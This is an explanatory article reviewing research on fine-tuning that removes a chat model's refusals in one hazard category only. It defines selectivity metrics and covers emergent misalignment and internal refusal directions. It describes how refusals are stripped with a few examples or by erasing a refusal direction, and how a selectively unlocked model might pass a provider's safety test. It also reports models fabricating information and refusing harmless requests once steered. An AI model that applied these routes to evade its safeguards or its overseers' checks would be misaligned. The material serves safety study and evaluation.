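# Fine-tuning that removes a language model's refusals in one hazard category and leaves the others in place

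## What does it mean to unlock one hazard category?

A chat model is a language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) trained to answer requests in conversation. Most developers also train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or help with a chemical weapon. Anyone who can train such a model further can weaken this behaviour. Selective unlocking weakens it in one hazard category, which is a named class of harmful requests in a policy or a test. The model stops refusing requests in that category and refuses those in other categories about as often as before.

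### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents and so acquires facts and skills, including dangerous ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the second stage, post-training, as extensive work to bring the model's behaviour into line with human preferences. Most refusals come from this stage. For example, OpenAI trained its downloadable gpt-oss models to refuse requests that break its safety policies (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

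Models often refuse with a stock phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, counted 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary the wording more and give reasons. The stock phrase may be part of the reason fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model learns a fixed refusal as a special case, unlike most of its other output, so it picks the refusal up quickly and later training can overwrite it just as quickly. It is less clear how far this applies to models that explain their refusals.

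Fine-tuning is that later training, in which someone trains a finished model further on a small set of new data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both can be done with common methods that adjust less than 1% of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output (together called its weights).

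Companies fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a house style or a specialist vocabulary, and can unintentionally remove refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on general question-and-answer data with no safety-related questions. In every case the models then fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests. Most of the effect disappeared when the team instead trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content, rather than training itself, weakens refusals.

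Deliberately removing a model's refusals can take very little data or money. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in two 2023 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat. The training cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models became more willing to help with a wide range of harmful requests, including bomb-making and malware, though the researchers had trained them on neither task. A selective loss of refusals would look quite different from this broad one.

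### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may or may not have the information to do so, and the wording of the refusal is a poor guide to which is true. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals from lack of knowledge with refusals for safety reasons and found that the two read alike and share some of the same internal mechanisms.

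Selective unlocking removes refusals so that the model will use what it already knows, but it doesn't teach the model anything new. The gpt-oss models show how much this distinction can matter. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the larger model scored 0.0 as released, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to refusal. They then trained the model both to stop refusing and to become better at biology, after which it scored above the human expert baseline on that test. Part of the gain across their biology tests came from removing the refusals and part from added ability.

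A model that refuses a question often does have the relevant knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models have hazardous knowledge that they refuse to state in open-ended answers, and that they have about as much knowledge on the questions they usually refuse as on those they never refuse.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals more easily than it can teach the model knowledge it lacks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added in post-training, though they could still use dangerous information that a user gave them. Filtering does not always leave a model ignorant of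 a subject. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets in the pretraining of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed no worse on biology tests than its general ability would predict.

A fall in the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines, therefore measures the model's willingness to answer, not its ability to answer well. The scoring can confuse the two. Most studies use a judge model, a language model that rates another model's answers for refusal or harmfulness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned some models on tasks with one-letter or one-word answers, and these models then answered safety questions with single characters. The judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

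### Two numbers for selectivity

To see whether a change is selective, an evaluator needs refusal rates by category. These come from a refusal benchmark, a collection of harmful requests for which refusal is scored as the only safe response. SORRY-Bench, used in both Canadian studies (Fraser's and Vishnubhotla's), has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The BeaverTails evaluation set has 700 requests in 14 categories, so what counts as "one category" depends on the benchmark.

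Hazard categories also overlap. A request for malware that steals personal data fits both malware and privacy equally well, and two evaluators may classify it differently. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) concede in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, a study of removing refusals for cybersecurity alone, that a domain could be seen as an arbitrary cluster of similar prompts, which may sit close to prompts from another domain inside the model. If training removes refusals for privacy along with those for malware, the cause may be how the requests were classified as much as the training itself.

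With that caution, two numbers define selectivity. Both compare the fine-tuned model with the original on the same requests, in percentage points:

- Target fall = refusal rate in the target category before fine-tuning, minus the rate after it.
- Off-target fall = the same difference for each of the other categories, averaged over those categories.

Unlocking is selective when the refusal rate falls sharply in the target category and hardly at all in the others. An example shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose a benchmark has ten categories with a hundred requests in each, and the original model refuses 90% of requests in every category. Two people each fine-tune a copy of the model.

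| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate for malware | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Refusal rate in each of the nine other categories | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Overall refusal rate | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Target fall | – | 80 points | 8 points |
| Off-target fall | – | 0 points | 8 points |

Both copies refuse 820 of the 1,000 requests. Model A now refuses almost no requests for help with malware, but its refusals in the other categories haven't changed. Model B refuses slightly less often in every category.

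The target fall divided by the off-target fall is a poor summary figure. It is undefined for Model A, whose off-target fall is zero, and it is unstable when the off-target fall is small. If Model A had lost two refusals among the 900 off-target requests, the ratio would be 360; with four lost, it would be 180, though the difference between those two results is too small to matter.

Unequal baselines cause a more serious problem, because a refusal rate cannot fall by more than its starting value. Suppose a model initially refuses 90% of malware requests but only 12% of requests in other categories, and fine-tuning lowers these rates to 10% and 2%. The falls are 80 and 10 points, so the ratio is 8. A model that starts at 90% in every category and ends at 10% for malware and 80% elsewhere has the same ratio, but it keeps eight-ninths of its off-target refusals, while the first model keeps only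 one-sixth. A low baseline also limits the fall in the target category. If a model initially refuses only 20% of malware requests, that rate can fall by at most 20 points, so with an off-target fall of 10 points the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if fine-tuning removes every malware refusal.

In these cases, the two drops in refusal rate and their ratio are misleading unless the starting rates are reported too. Real baselines do differ this much. Before Hadetskyi and colleagues altered Kimi K2, a very large open-weight model, it refused every chemical and biological request in one benchmark they used, but only half of the copyright requests. A baseline depends on the set of questions as well as the model. Kimi K2's starting rate was 88% for computer crime on that benchmark, but 100% for cybersecurity on the team's own question set.

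The off-target average can hide a large fall in one category. If one of nine categories loses 45 points and the rest lose nothing, the average falls by only 5 points, so the rate for each category is worth reporting whatever the average is. Small falls may also be noise. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning of one model and changed only the random seed, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. "Close to zero" therefore has to mean within the spread that repeated runs produce.

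### Who could do it, and why keep the other refusals

People who hold a copy of an open-weight model have the widest access. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes such a model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall. Without going through any company, the holder can fine-tune the model on any data or use abliteration, which suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal by editing the weights directly, without training on examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include tests of how a malicious party could modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

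A customer of hosted fine-tuning has less freedom. The customer uploads data, the developer or a cloud company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can use the altered model but never receives its weights. The provider can inspect the data and test the resulting model, and some do. In January 2024 Stanford HAI listed six large companies that offered or had announced such a service. OpenAI has since begun to close its own. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records a notice of 7 May 2026 to customers of its self-serve platform, and an email quoted in a thread on the company's developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, gives existing active customers until 6 January 2027 to start new training. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

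A model's developer can also deliberately lower refusals in one area for vetted users. OpenAI did so in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less in legitimate cybersecurity work. OpenAI explains in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wants defenders to meet fewer obstacles, and is starting with vetted security firms, organisations and researchers because the model is more permissive.

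Keeping the other refusals is more useful when someone else will examine the model. A person who runs an open-weight model in private gains little from them, and "uncensored" copies of many such models, made to refuse as little as possible, are already available. A customer of hosted fine-tuning, however, might hope that a model that still refuses most harmful requests will pass the provider's test. A firm that sells a hacking assistant might want it to keep refusing requests for hate speech so that the product stays presentable. Both motives are inferences from what such people stand to gain.

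Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work at the company Cracken AI, give a more respectable motive. They write that their project arose from a practical need for the best possible model for authorised offensive security work, meaning attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. They cite as an advantage that their method preserves substantial safety outside cybersecurity, which the public uncensored versions of the same model do not. Nothing in their account suggests that they wanted to evade a check.

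## Does training on one kind of harm remove only that kind of refusal?

In most of the few experiments on this question, models trained to comply with one kind of harmful request also complied more with other kinds. The most direct evidence comes from a single study of two small models, though, and the breadth of the effect may depend on the training method and on how researchers categorize harms.

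### Eight prompts from one category

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained copies of two open-weight chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on one hazard category. They used reinforcement fine-tuning, which requires harmful requests but no harmful answers to imitate. A judge model gave higher scores to answers that violated a safety policy more seriously.

The requests came from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark whose categories follow government regulations and company policies. Kabir and Tiganj chose six of them: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, and violence and extremism. They trained each copy on only eight prompts from one category. (Russinovich and colleagues report in another 2026 paper that one prompt can be enough to undo a model's safety training.) Kabir and Tiganj then tested every copy on 16 categories.

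Copies of the model trained on one category of harm gave harmful answers in almost every category. A second judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the overall mean was about 4.6. Scores were slightly higher in the category a copy had trained on than in the others. The copy trained on privacy was the main exception to this spread across categories, and Kabir and Tiganj do not explain why it differed.

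A mean harmfulness score sets an upper limit on the refusal rate, though it doesn't measure that rate directly. If every refusal scores 1 and every other answer scores 5, a mean of 4.6 corresponds to a refusal rate of 10%. If some of the other answers score below 5, the rate is lower. On average, then, the copies refused at most about 10% of harmful requests, including requests in categories they had never trained on.

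Kabir and Tiganj also compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The activations of copies trained on different categories were more like one another than like those of the original model. They take this as a sign that training on any one category moves the model towards the same unsafe state. Some of the resemblance could instead come from the shared training method.

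The models may have learned never to decline a request, which would remove refusals in every category without involving harm in particular. This is plausible because in the main part of the study, which used prompts from a mix of categories, reinforcement fine-tuning also made the models claim to have done things they cannot do. On a test with questions about things that do not exist, Llama invented information in 97% of cases, up from 16% before training, and Qwen did so in 99%, up from 61%.

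However, further training could reverse one kind of compliance and leave most of the other in place. A short round reduced Llama's rate of invention to 2% and Qwen's to 79%. Harmful compliance fell by about five percentage points in Llama and barely changed in Qwen.

### How far the result reaches

Kabir and Tiganj measured how far a change spreads when nobody tries to contain it, so their result does not rule out removing refusals in only one category. Hadetskyi and colleagues report preserving substantial refusals outside cybersecurity with another method.

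The scale also limits how large a selective effect the test can show. Because the mean outside the trained category is already about 4.6, the trained category can score at most 0.4 points higher. Scores taken earlier in training, before they approached the maximum, might have shown a wider gap, or none.

The cross-category comparison measures harmfulness only after training, so it cannot be used to calculate the target fall and off-target fall defined earlier. If a model answered most requests in an AIR-Bench category before training, it would score high there afterwards whatever the training had done. The two original models already complied with just under a quarter of the harmful requests in a separate pool.

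Kabir and Tiganj also acknowledge that they tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not repeat the training with different random seeds. Fraser and colleagues saw a nine-point spread in unsafe compliance when they changed only the seed, so the slight advantage of the trained category and the privacy exception could both be noise. Kabir and Tiganj also note that judge models supplied both the training and test scores, and that either judge may make systematic errors.

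The category test also leaves out supervised fine-tuning, the more common method. In the main comparison, supervised fine-tuning disrupted the models far more than reinforcement fine-tuning did. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 77% to 2% after supervised fine-tuning but stayed at about 77% after reinforcement fine-tuning. A change this disruptive might well spread across hazard categories. It might also leave a model giving confused answers that neither refuse nor help, which would make the spread hard to measure. Kabir and Tiganj caution that they did not fully match the two procedures, so some of the damage may come from the settings they chose.

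A fuller test would train on each category separately, using both methods, and report refusal rates in every category before and after training. No one appears to have published such a test by autumn 2026.

### A category left out of the training data

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) provide some evidence about supervised fine-tuning. They trained Meta's model on synthetic examples of harmful requests and answers, then gave it 783 questions in seven categories, including hate, misinformation and hacking. The original model refused 744 of these questions (95%). The fine-tuned model refused five, with no more than two in any category.

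After the training, the team added 103 questions in an eighth category, copyright. The training data contained nothing on copyright, but the altered model still answered most of these questions. Its refusal rate over all eight categories was 1.9%, which works out to about 12 refusals among the copyright questions. A human reader checked every answer, so this count does not depend on a judge model or automatic phrase matching alone.

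Lermen and colleagues describe this as a loss of refusals that generalised to an untrained category. The loss was incomplete, since the model still refused about 12% of copyright questions, compared with under 1% of the rest. The share of copyright refusals that survived depends on how often the original model refused those questions, and the 95% figure covers only the other seven categories. If the original rate for copyright was also 95%, about an eighth of the refusals survived, but if it was 30%, two-fifths did. The lower rate is plausible because many of the copyright questions were fairly harmless requests for information about protected works.

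The experiment also differs from selective unlocking because its training data covered many kinds of harm but not copyright. A model trained to comply with requests about hate, fraud and hacking will probably comply with a copyright request more readily than a model trained on hacking alone. The copyright result fits the broad spread that Kabir and Tiganj found, but it is weaker evidence about training on a single category.

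### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects, offers a possible explanation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models trained only to write insecure code, which can go on to endorse extremist politics and misogyny.

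In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) studied why the bad behaviour does not stay narrow. They used measures of efficiency and stability to show that a model reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). In general terms, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the training data well, and stable if small disturbances do not spoil the fit. Soligo's team obtained the narrow solution only by adding a constraint to the training.

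The general solution might be easier to learn because the model doesn't have to check the subject. Suppose that all the training examples contain bad medical advice. A model can fit them by giving bad advice about medicine only, or about everything. The narrow solution requires it to learn a check on the subject as well as the bad behaviour, but the check doesn't improve its fit because the examples contain no other subjects. The same reasoning would apply to refusals. A model trained on privacy requests can fit its training by complying with everything, without checking whether a request concerns privacy.

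Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule, which sets how strongly training adjusts the weights at each stage. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules, then looked for a run that fitted the financial data better than another run but also behaved better on other questions. With only 24 test questions, some runs that fitted the data better also seemed to behave better, by 16 or 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 questions or more, the largest such gap shrank to between two and five points, so most of the apparent advantage came from the small sample.

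In the same experiment, runs that fitted the financial data more closely tended to behave worse on other subjects. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the correlation between how poorly a run fitted its training data and how well it behaved was 0.84. This suggests that an attacker who trained harder on the target would also cause more bad behaviour outside it. But the experiment covers only one model, one dataset and one kind of adjustment, so it cannot rule out that other kinds of training might change behaviour only in the target area.

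Not every model shows the broad effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and reports very large differences in how far they shift after narrow fine-tuning. Model size does not clearly predict the shift. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models in the comparison, shows almost none. A score near zero could mean that a model learned the bad behaviour narrowly, which would be an example of selectivity, or that it hardly learned it at all. Either way, results from Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 may be a poor guide to current models.

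Pretraining may explain some of the variation between models. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, tested this idea on tiny networks that learned two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. The team then trained each network to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Networks that had seen mostly one task at the start of pretraining refused only the intended task. Networks that had seen both tasks equally often throughout pretraining also refused the other task, especially early in fine-tuning.

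The two groups of networks had organised the tasks differently. When the team disabled one component in the first group, accuracy on one task fell to 2% while accuracy on the other stayed at 99%. In the second group, disabling the same component cut accuracy on both tasks, to about 52% and 43%. A change to a shared component affects every task that uses it, which would explain the spillover. These networks are far simpler than a chat model, and the training added refusals, whereas selective unlocking removes them. But the experiment shows that identical fine-tuning can have a narrow effect in one network and a broad effect in another.

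### Bad advice is not the same as a dropped refusal

The emergent misalignment explanation relies on an analogy. Those experiments usually train a model to give worse answers to ordinary questions it would answer anyway, whereas selective unlocking trains it to answer questions it would normally refuse. The two behaviours could spread in different ways.

One critic, Peter Johnson, predicts in an online discussion of the emergent-misalignment research that no amount of training on bad answers to ordinary questions will make a model answer requests it has learned to refuse, unless the training data also include answers to such requests. He argues that the first few words of a model's reply determine whether it refuses, and that training on bad advice changes what comes after those words without training the model to start an answer it would normally withhold.

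Johnson allows exceptions for models that reason before deciding to refuse and for models that explain themselves before refusing. These exceptions could cover much of the current market, since many newer models reason before answering and give reasons when they refuse.

Johnson offers a prediction but no experiment, and some of the figures from Zhang and colleagues seem to conflict with it. After training on financial advice alone, their models averaged about 22 out of 100 for harmlessness on the 320 questions about harmful subjects, and about 68 on ordinary user questions. The judge was told not to count a merely unhelpful answer as harmful, so a plain refusal should have scored close to 100. With an average of 22, the models could have refused at most about a fifth of the questions about harmful subjects. This counts against Johnson's prediction only if the original model refused most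 of those questions, which the averages after training cannot establish.

Kabir and Tiganj trained their models directly on requests that a safe model should refuse, so their result holds even if the analogy fails. It would then need a different explanation, such as the proposal in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) that different types of harmful answers rely on shared mechanisms inside the model.

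### What counts as a different domain?

Critics also question how broad the effect is. The researchers define a domain by its subject, so by their definition a model trained on bad medical advice has crossed into a new domain when it recommends a pyramid scheme. Johnson replies that both are bad advice, so the model has only generalised to a similar behaviour. He points out that training on insecure code, which resembles advice much less, has a much weaker effect on answers about other subjects. By his rough count, only about 6% of those answers were misaligned, 61% were still acceptable, and the rest were incoherent. He thinks bad behaviour spreads in proportion to similarity, like anything else a model learns, and that "emergent misalignment" is a misleading name for it.

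Askin and colleagues tested the two meanings of "domain", subject and task, separately. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), trained a model on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations at a time, and tested it on all 12. Changing the subject between training and testing made relatively little difference to how often the model misbehaved. Changing the task made more difference, and misbehaviour was usually most frequent when the test task matched the training task. Training on either advice or tutoring also readily produced misbehaviour in the other, perhaps because both can involve telling a person what to do.

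The team found the same pattern in a small model trained on an artificial language, which let them control exactly how similar the subjects and tasks were. Bad behaviour persisted when the subject changed but dropped sharply when the task changed, even if the subjects were similar. But when the team retrained the misbehaving chat models on good answers from a single combination of subject and task, misbehaviour usually fell to almost nothing, whichever task they chose.

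In these results, bad behaviour spreads easily across subjects, as the original researchers claimed, but less easily across tasks, as we would expect from Johnson's account. Zhang and colleagues found something similar inside their models. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two changed afterwards. This link was strong in a middle layer and much weaker in the last. The evidence suggests that how far a change spreads depends partly on which questions the original model represents similarly, and these groupings need not match the categories in a policy document.

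Hazard categories often differ in task as well as subject. Requests in a malware category are often for programs, while requests about chemical weapons are more likely to be for explanations. If refusals follow the pattern that Askin and colleagues found, training on requests for harmful explanations in one category should affect requests for explanations in others more than requests for code. A refusal benchmark that sorts its questions by subject alone would miss this difference. Kabir and Tiganj's eight test prompts don't separate subject from task either, so they cannot show which of the two caused the privacy-trained model to behave differently.

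## Is refusal one mechanism inside the model or several?

Measurements inside small open-weight models suggest that a model recognises different kinds of harmful request in partly different ways but refuses them through much the same mechanism. That would help explain why training a model to stop refusing in one hazard category usually weakens its refusals in others. Removing refusals in only one category might still be possible, because a model that internally distinguishes malware from hate speech could in principle treat the two differently.

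Recognising that a request is harmful, refusing it, and producing the harmful answer are three different abilities that are easy to confuse. Hazard categories may share a mechanism for one ability and have separate mechanisms for another, so evidence about how models produce harmful answers doesn't settle how refusal works.

### How researchers compute a refusal direction

Each layer of a chat model (one of the successive stages of its computation) produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat a list of 3,584 numbers, for example, as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. They look for a direction in this space that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers.

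The usual method is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set H of harmful requests and a set B of harmless ones, and record the activations a(x) for each request x at the same place in the model. They average each set and subtract:

r = (1/|H|) Σ a(x), summed over H, − (1/|B|) Σ a(x), summed over B

Here |H| and |B| are the numbers of requests in the two sets, and r is the refusal direction. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r = (4, 0), because the two sets differ on average only in the first activation. The strength of the refusal signal for a new request x is the component of its activations along r, a(x) · r / |r|. A request with activations (4, 7) would have a strength of 4.

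Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such a direction for 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction from a model's activations, setting its strength to zero for every request, the model refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it during harmless requests, the model refused those too. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

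Removing the direction had a weaker effect in some conditions. On a second benchmark, Llama-2 70B without the direction gave harmful answers to 63% of requests, but to only 4% when it was also given the developer's default safety instructions. Some models may therefore have other mechanisms that produce refusals.

Arditi and colleagues also pooled harmful requests from four collections without separating them by category. Averaging over many kinds of harm gives one direction no matter how many mechanisms the model has. Erasing that direction removed refusals widely, so the different kinds of refusal probably have something in common. But the experiment could not show whether refusals of, for example, hate speech and weapons requests also have their own directions.

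### Separate directions for separate kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Seven kinds concern content policy, including hate speech and help with crimes. The other four concern requests that a model cannot sensibly fulfil, such as an incomplete question or one that treats the model as a person.

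The team compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, typical similarities were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0. Much of this variety comes from refusals that have nothing to do with hazards, so it is weaker evidence for several mechanisms than it first appears. The directions for hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.917, and the four content categories the team took from SORRY-Bench all had similarities of at least 0.73 with one another.

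The refusal directions for hate speech and crime still differ slightly. Recomputing either one from different samples of requests in the same category gave directions with a similarity of about 0.99, so sampling alone does not explain the lower similarity of 0.917 between the two categories.

Adding any of the 11 directions at full strength usually made a model refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that always cited the model's own limits. The directions for hate speech and crime both mostly produced refusals that cited safety or ethics, so the wording is a much better guide to whether a direction concerns a hazard than to which hazard it concerns.

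Joad and colleagues' experiments with erasing directions are more relevant to selective unlocking, which also removes refusals. They erased one direction computed from safety-related requests and tested Gemma on requests it had originally refused. Refusals fell from 100% to zero for hate speech and crime. For the four kinds of refusal unrelated to content policy, the model still refused 34% to 45% of requests. In this test, refusals of hate speech and crime shared a mechanism that the other refusals only partly depended on.

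Directions computed from a single category had much less effect. The team tested them on 227 requests of all 11 kinds that Gemma had refused. Erasing the hate-speech direction changed one of these refusals (0.4%), and erasing the crime direction changed 14%. The best direction computed from a broader set of requests changed 81%.

The hate-speech direction removed almost no refusals in any category, even though the pool included hate-speech requests. A direction that controlled only hate-speech refusals should have removed many of them, so the weak effect does not suggest that each category has its own mechanism. The crime direction may have been selective, but the team did not report its effect on crime requests separately.

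The results also depended heavily on which requests were used to compute the direction. A direction from one general set of safety requests changed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while one from a selected set in the same collection changed 76%. A difference of means finds what distinguishes two sets of requests, which may not be what makes the model refuse. So if a category's direction fails to change refusals, that is weak evidence that the category has a separate refusal mechanism.

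Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 simpler components. This network is trained to represent activations as combinations of a few components at a time. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 components that best distinguished refused requests from answered ones. Almost 900 components appeared in all 11 lists. Lists this long may contain many components that barely distinguish the requests, which would inflate the overlap. Still, the different directions have similar effects, which fits the team's view that the kinds of refusal share a common core with some specialised additions.

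### A selective result that does not compare two hazards

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) selectively reduced refusals in Gemma-2-9B. When they disabled 250 components associated with harmful requests, the refusal rate for those requests fell from 100% to 55%, while the rate for the comparison category stayed at 100%. When they instead disabled 250 components associated with the comparison category, its refusal rate fell to 35% and the rate for harmful requests fell to 95%.

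The experiment compared requests about controlled substances and weapons, grouped as one harmful category, with questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. It therefore shows that refusals to help with something dangerous can be separated from refusals to disclose the model's instructions. Because drugs and weapons were in the same category, it cannot show whether the model would still refuse drug requests if its refusals of weapons requests were removed.

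The directions for the two kinds of refusal were also dissimilar to begin with. Their cosine similarity was about 0.25, compared with 0.917 for hate speech and crime in the same model, so removing refusals for one hazard while keeping them for another would probably be harder.

The figures are also rough, since each category had at most 20 test prompts and a single answer moves a rate by at least five points. The refusal rate in the comparison category fell to 35%, but a judge model found little increase in what Gemma disclosed. Many formal refusals had become evasive answers, which the automatic refusal count missed.

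The experiments on wording support a partly shared mechanism. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests to questions about the model itself, the model still refused most of them but began to talk about danger and illegality. Such words and phrases rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens (pieces of text). In a related test on ordinary questions, the model refused to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

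### Recognising harm without refusing it

Another limitation of the difference of means is that the requests in set H are harmful and the model refuses them, while those in set B are harmless and the model answers them. The resulting direction could therefore represent the harm, the refusal or both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. They measured activations in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting markers that follow it. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests were similar whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the markers, activations for accepted requests were similar whether or not the requests were harmful.

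The team then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the markers. In Llama-2 the two had a similarity of only about 0.1. To test what each direction does, the team gave the model a harmless request and then asked whether the request could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch to "Certainly", as if it judged the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction seems to produce the language of refusal without changing the model's judgement.

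Harmfulness directions also varied more across hazard categories than refusal directions did. In Qwen2-7B, the harmfulness direction for a category covering hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the same category's refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.89 with the other refusal directions. A category's own harmfulness direction also changed the model's judgement of requests in that category more than other categories' harmfulness directions did. This is the best evidence that a model distinguishes between hazards much more when recognising them than when refusing requests.

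A model's internal signal that a request is harmful also survives fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness signal for those requests hardly changed.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effects of fine-tuning on one area may spread to others because fine-tuning often acts on refusal representations that different areas share. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with their finding that the refusal and harmfulness signals changed little after fine-tuning. Perhaps training mainly changes how later parts of the model respond to the refusal signal. If all hazards share that response, removing it would still weaken refusals in every category.

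These measurements stop just before the reply begins. A model that writes out long reasoning before it replies may decide whether to refuse during that reasoning, so the division between the two places may not hold in many current models.

### Different weights for different domains

A direction describes a model's activations, but fine-tuning changes its weights. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) studied which weights affect refusal in five domains: hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law. They scored rows of weights, each of which produces one number in a layer's output, to find rows that help a model comply with harmful requests. Setting those rows to zero made the model refuse more.

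They measured the overlap between two domains' lists of rows by dividing the number of rows in both lists by the number in at least one. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap was 0.445 between hate and crime and 0.287 between medicine and law, but at most 0.13 between a domain in one pair and a domain in the other. If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.445 means they share about 62% of their rows, and 0.13 means about 23%. The same grouping was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

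The overlaps suggest that refusals may be easier to separate for some pairs of categories than for others, but they don't show that each pair has its own mechanism. When Eswar and colleagues scored the same domain with two different methods, the resulting lists of rows overlapped by only 0.03 to 0.06, yet removing the rows on either list increased refusals. A model evidently has many different sets of weights that affect refusal, so two domains could have different lists and still share a mechanism.

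The effects also spread further than expected from the lists. On Llama-3.1-8B, models altered for hate or crime alone refused between 76% and 98% of requests on SORRY-Bench, which covers many other categories. On a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, their refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

The experiment is better evidence about adding refusals than about removing them, and it doesn't cover malware or weapons. Medicine and law may also differ from the other domains because models often answer questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused about 2% of the legal requests, compared with 49% of those about hate. The gap between the two pairs could therefore partly reflect how often a model already refused requests in each domain.

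### Producing the harmful answer

Even if each hazard category had its own refusal mechanism, harmful answers in different categories could depend on the same weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports experiments on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers estimated which individual weights help a model produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They pruned those weights (set them to zero), then used jailbreaks (methods that get around refusals) to test what the model could still produce.

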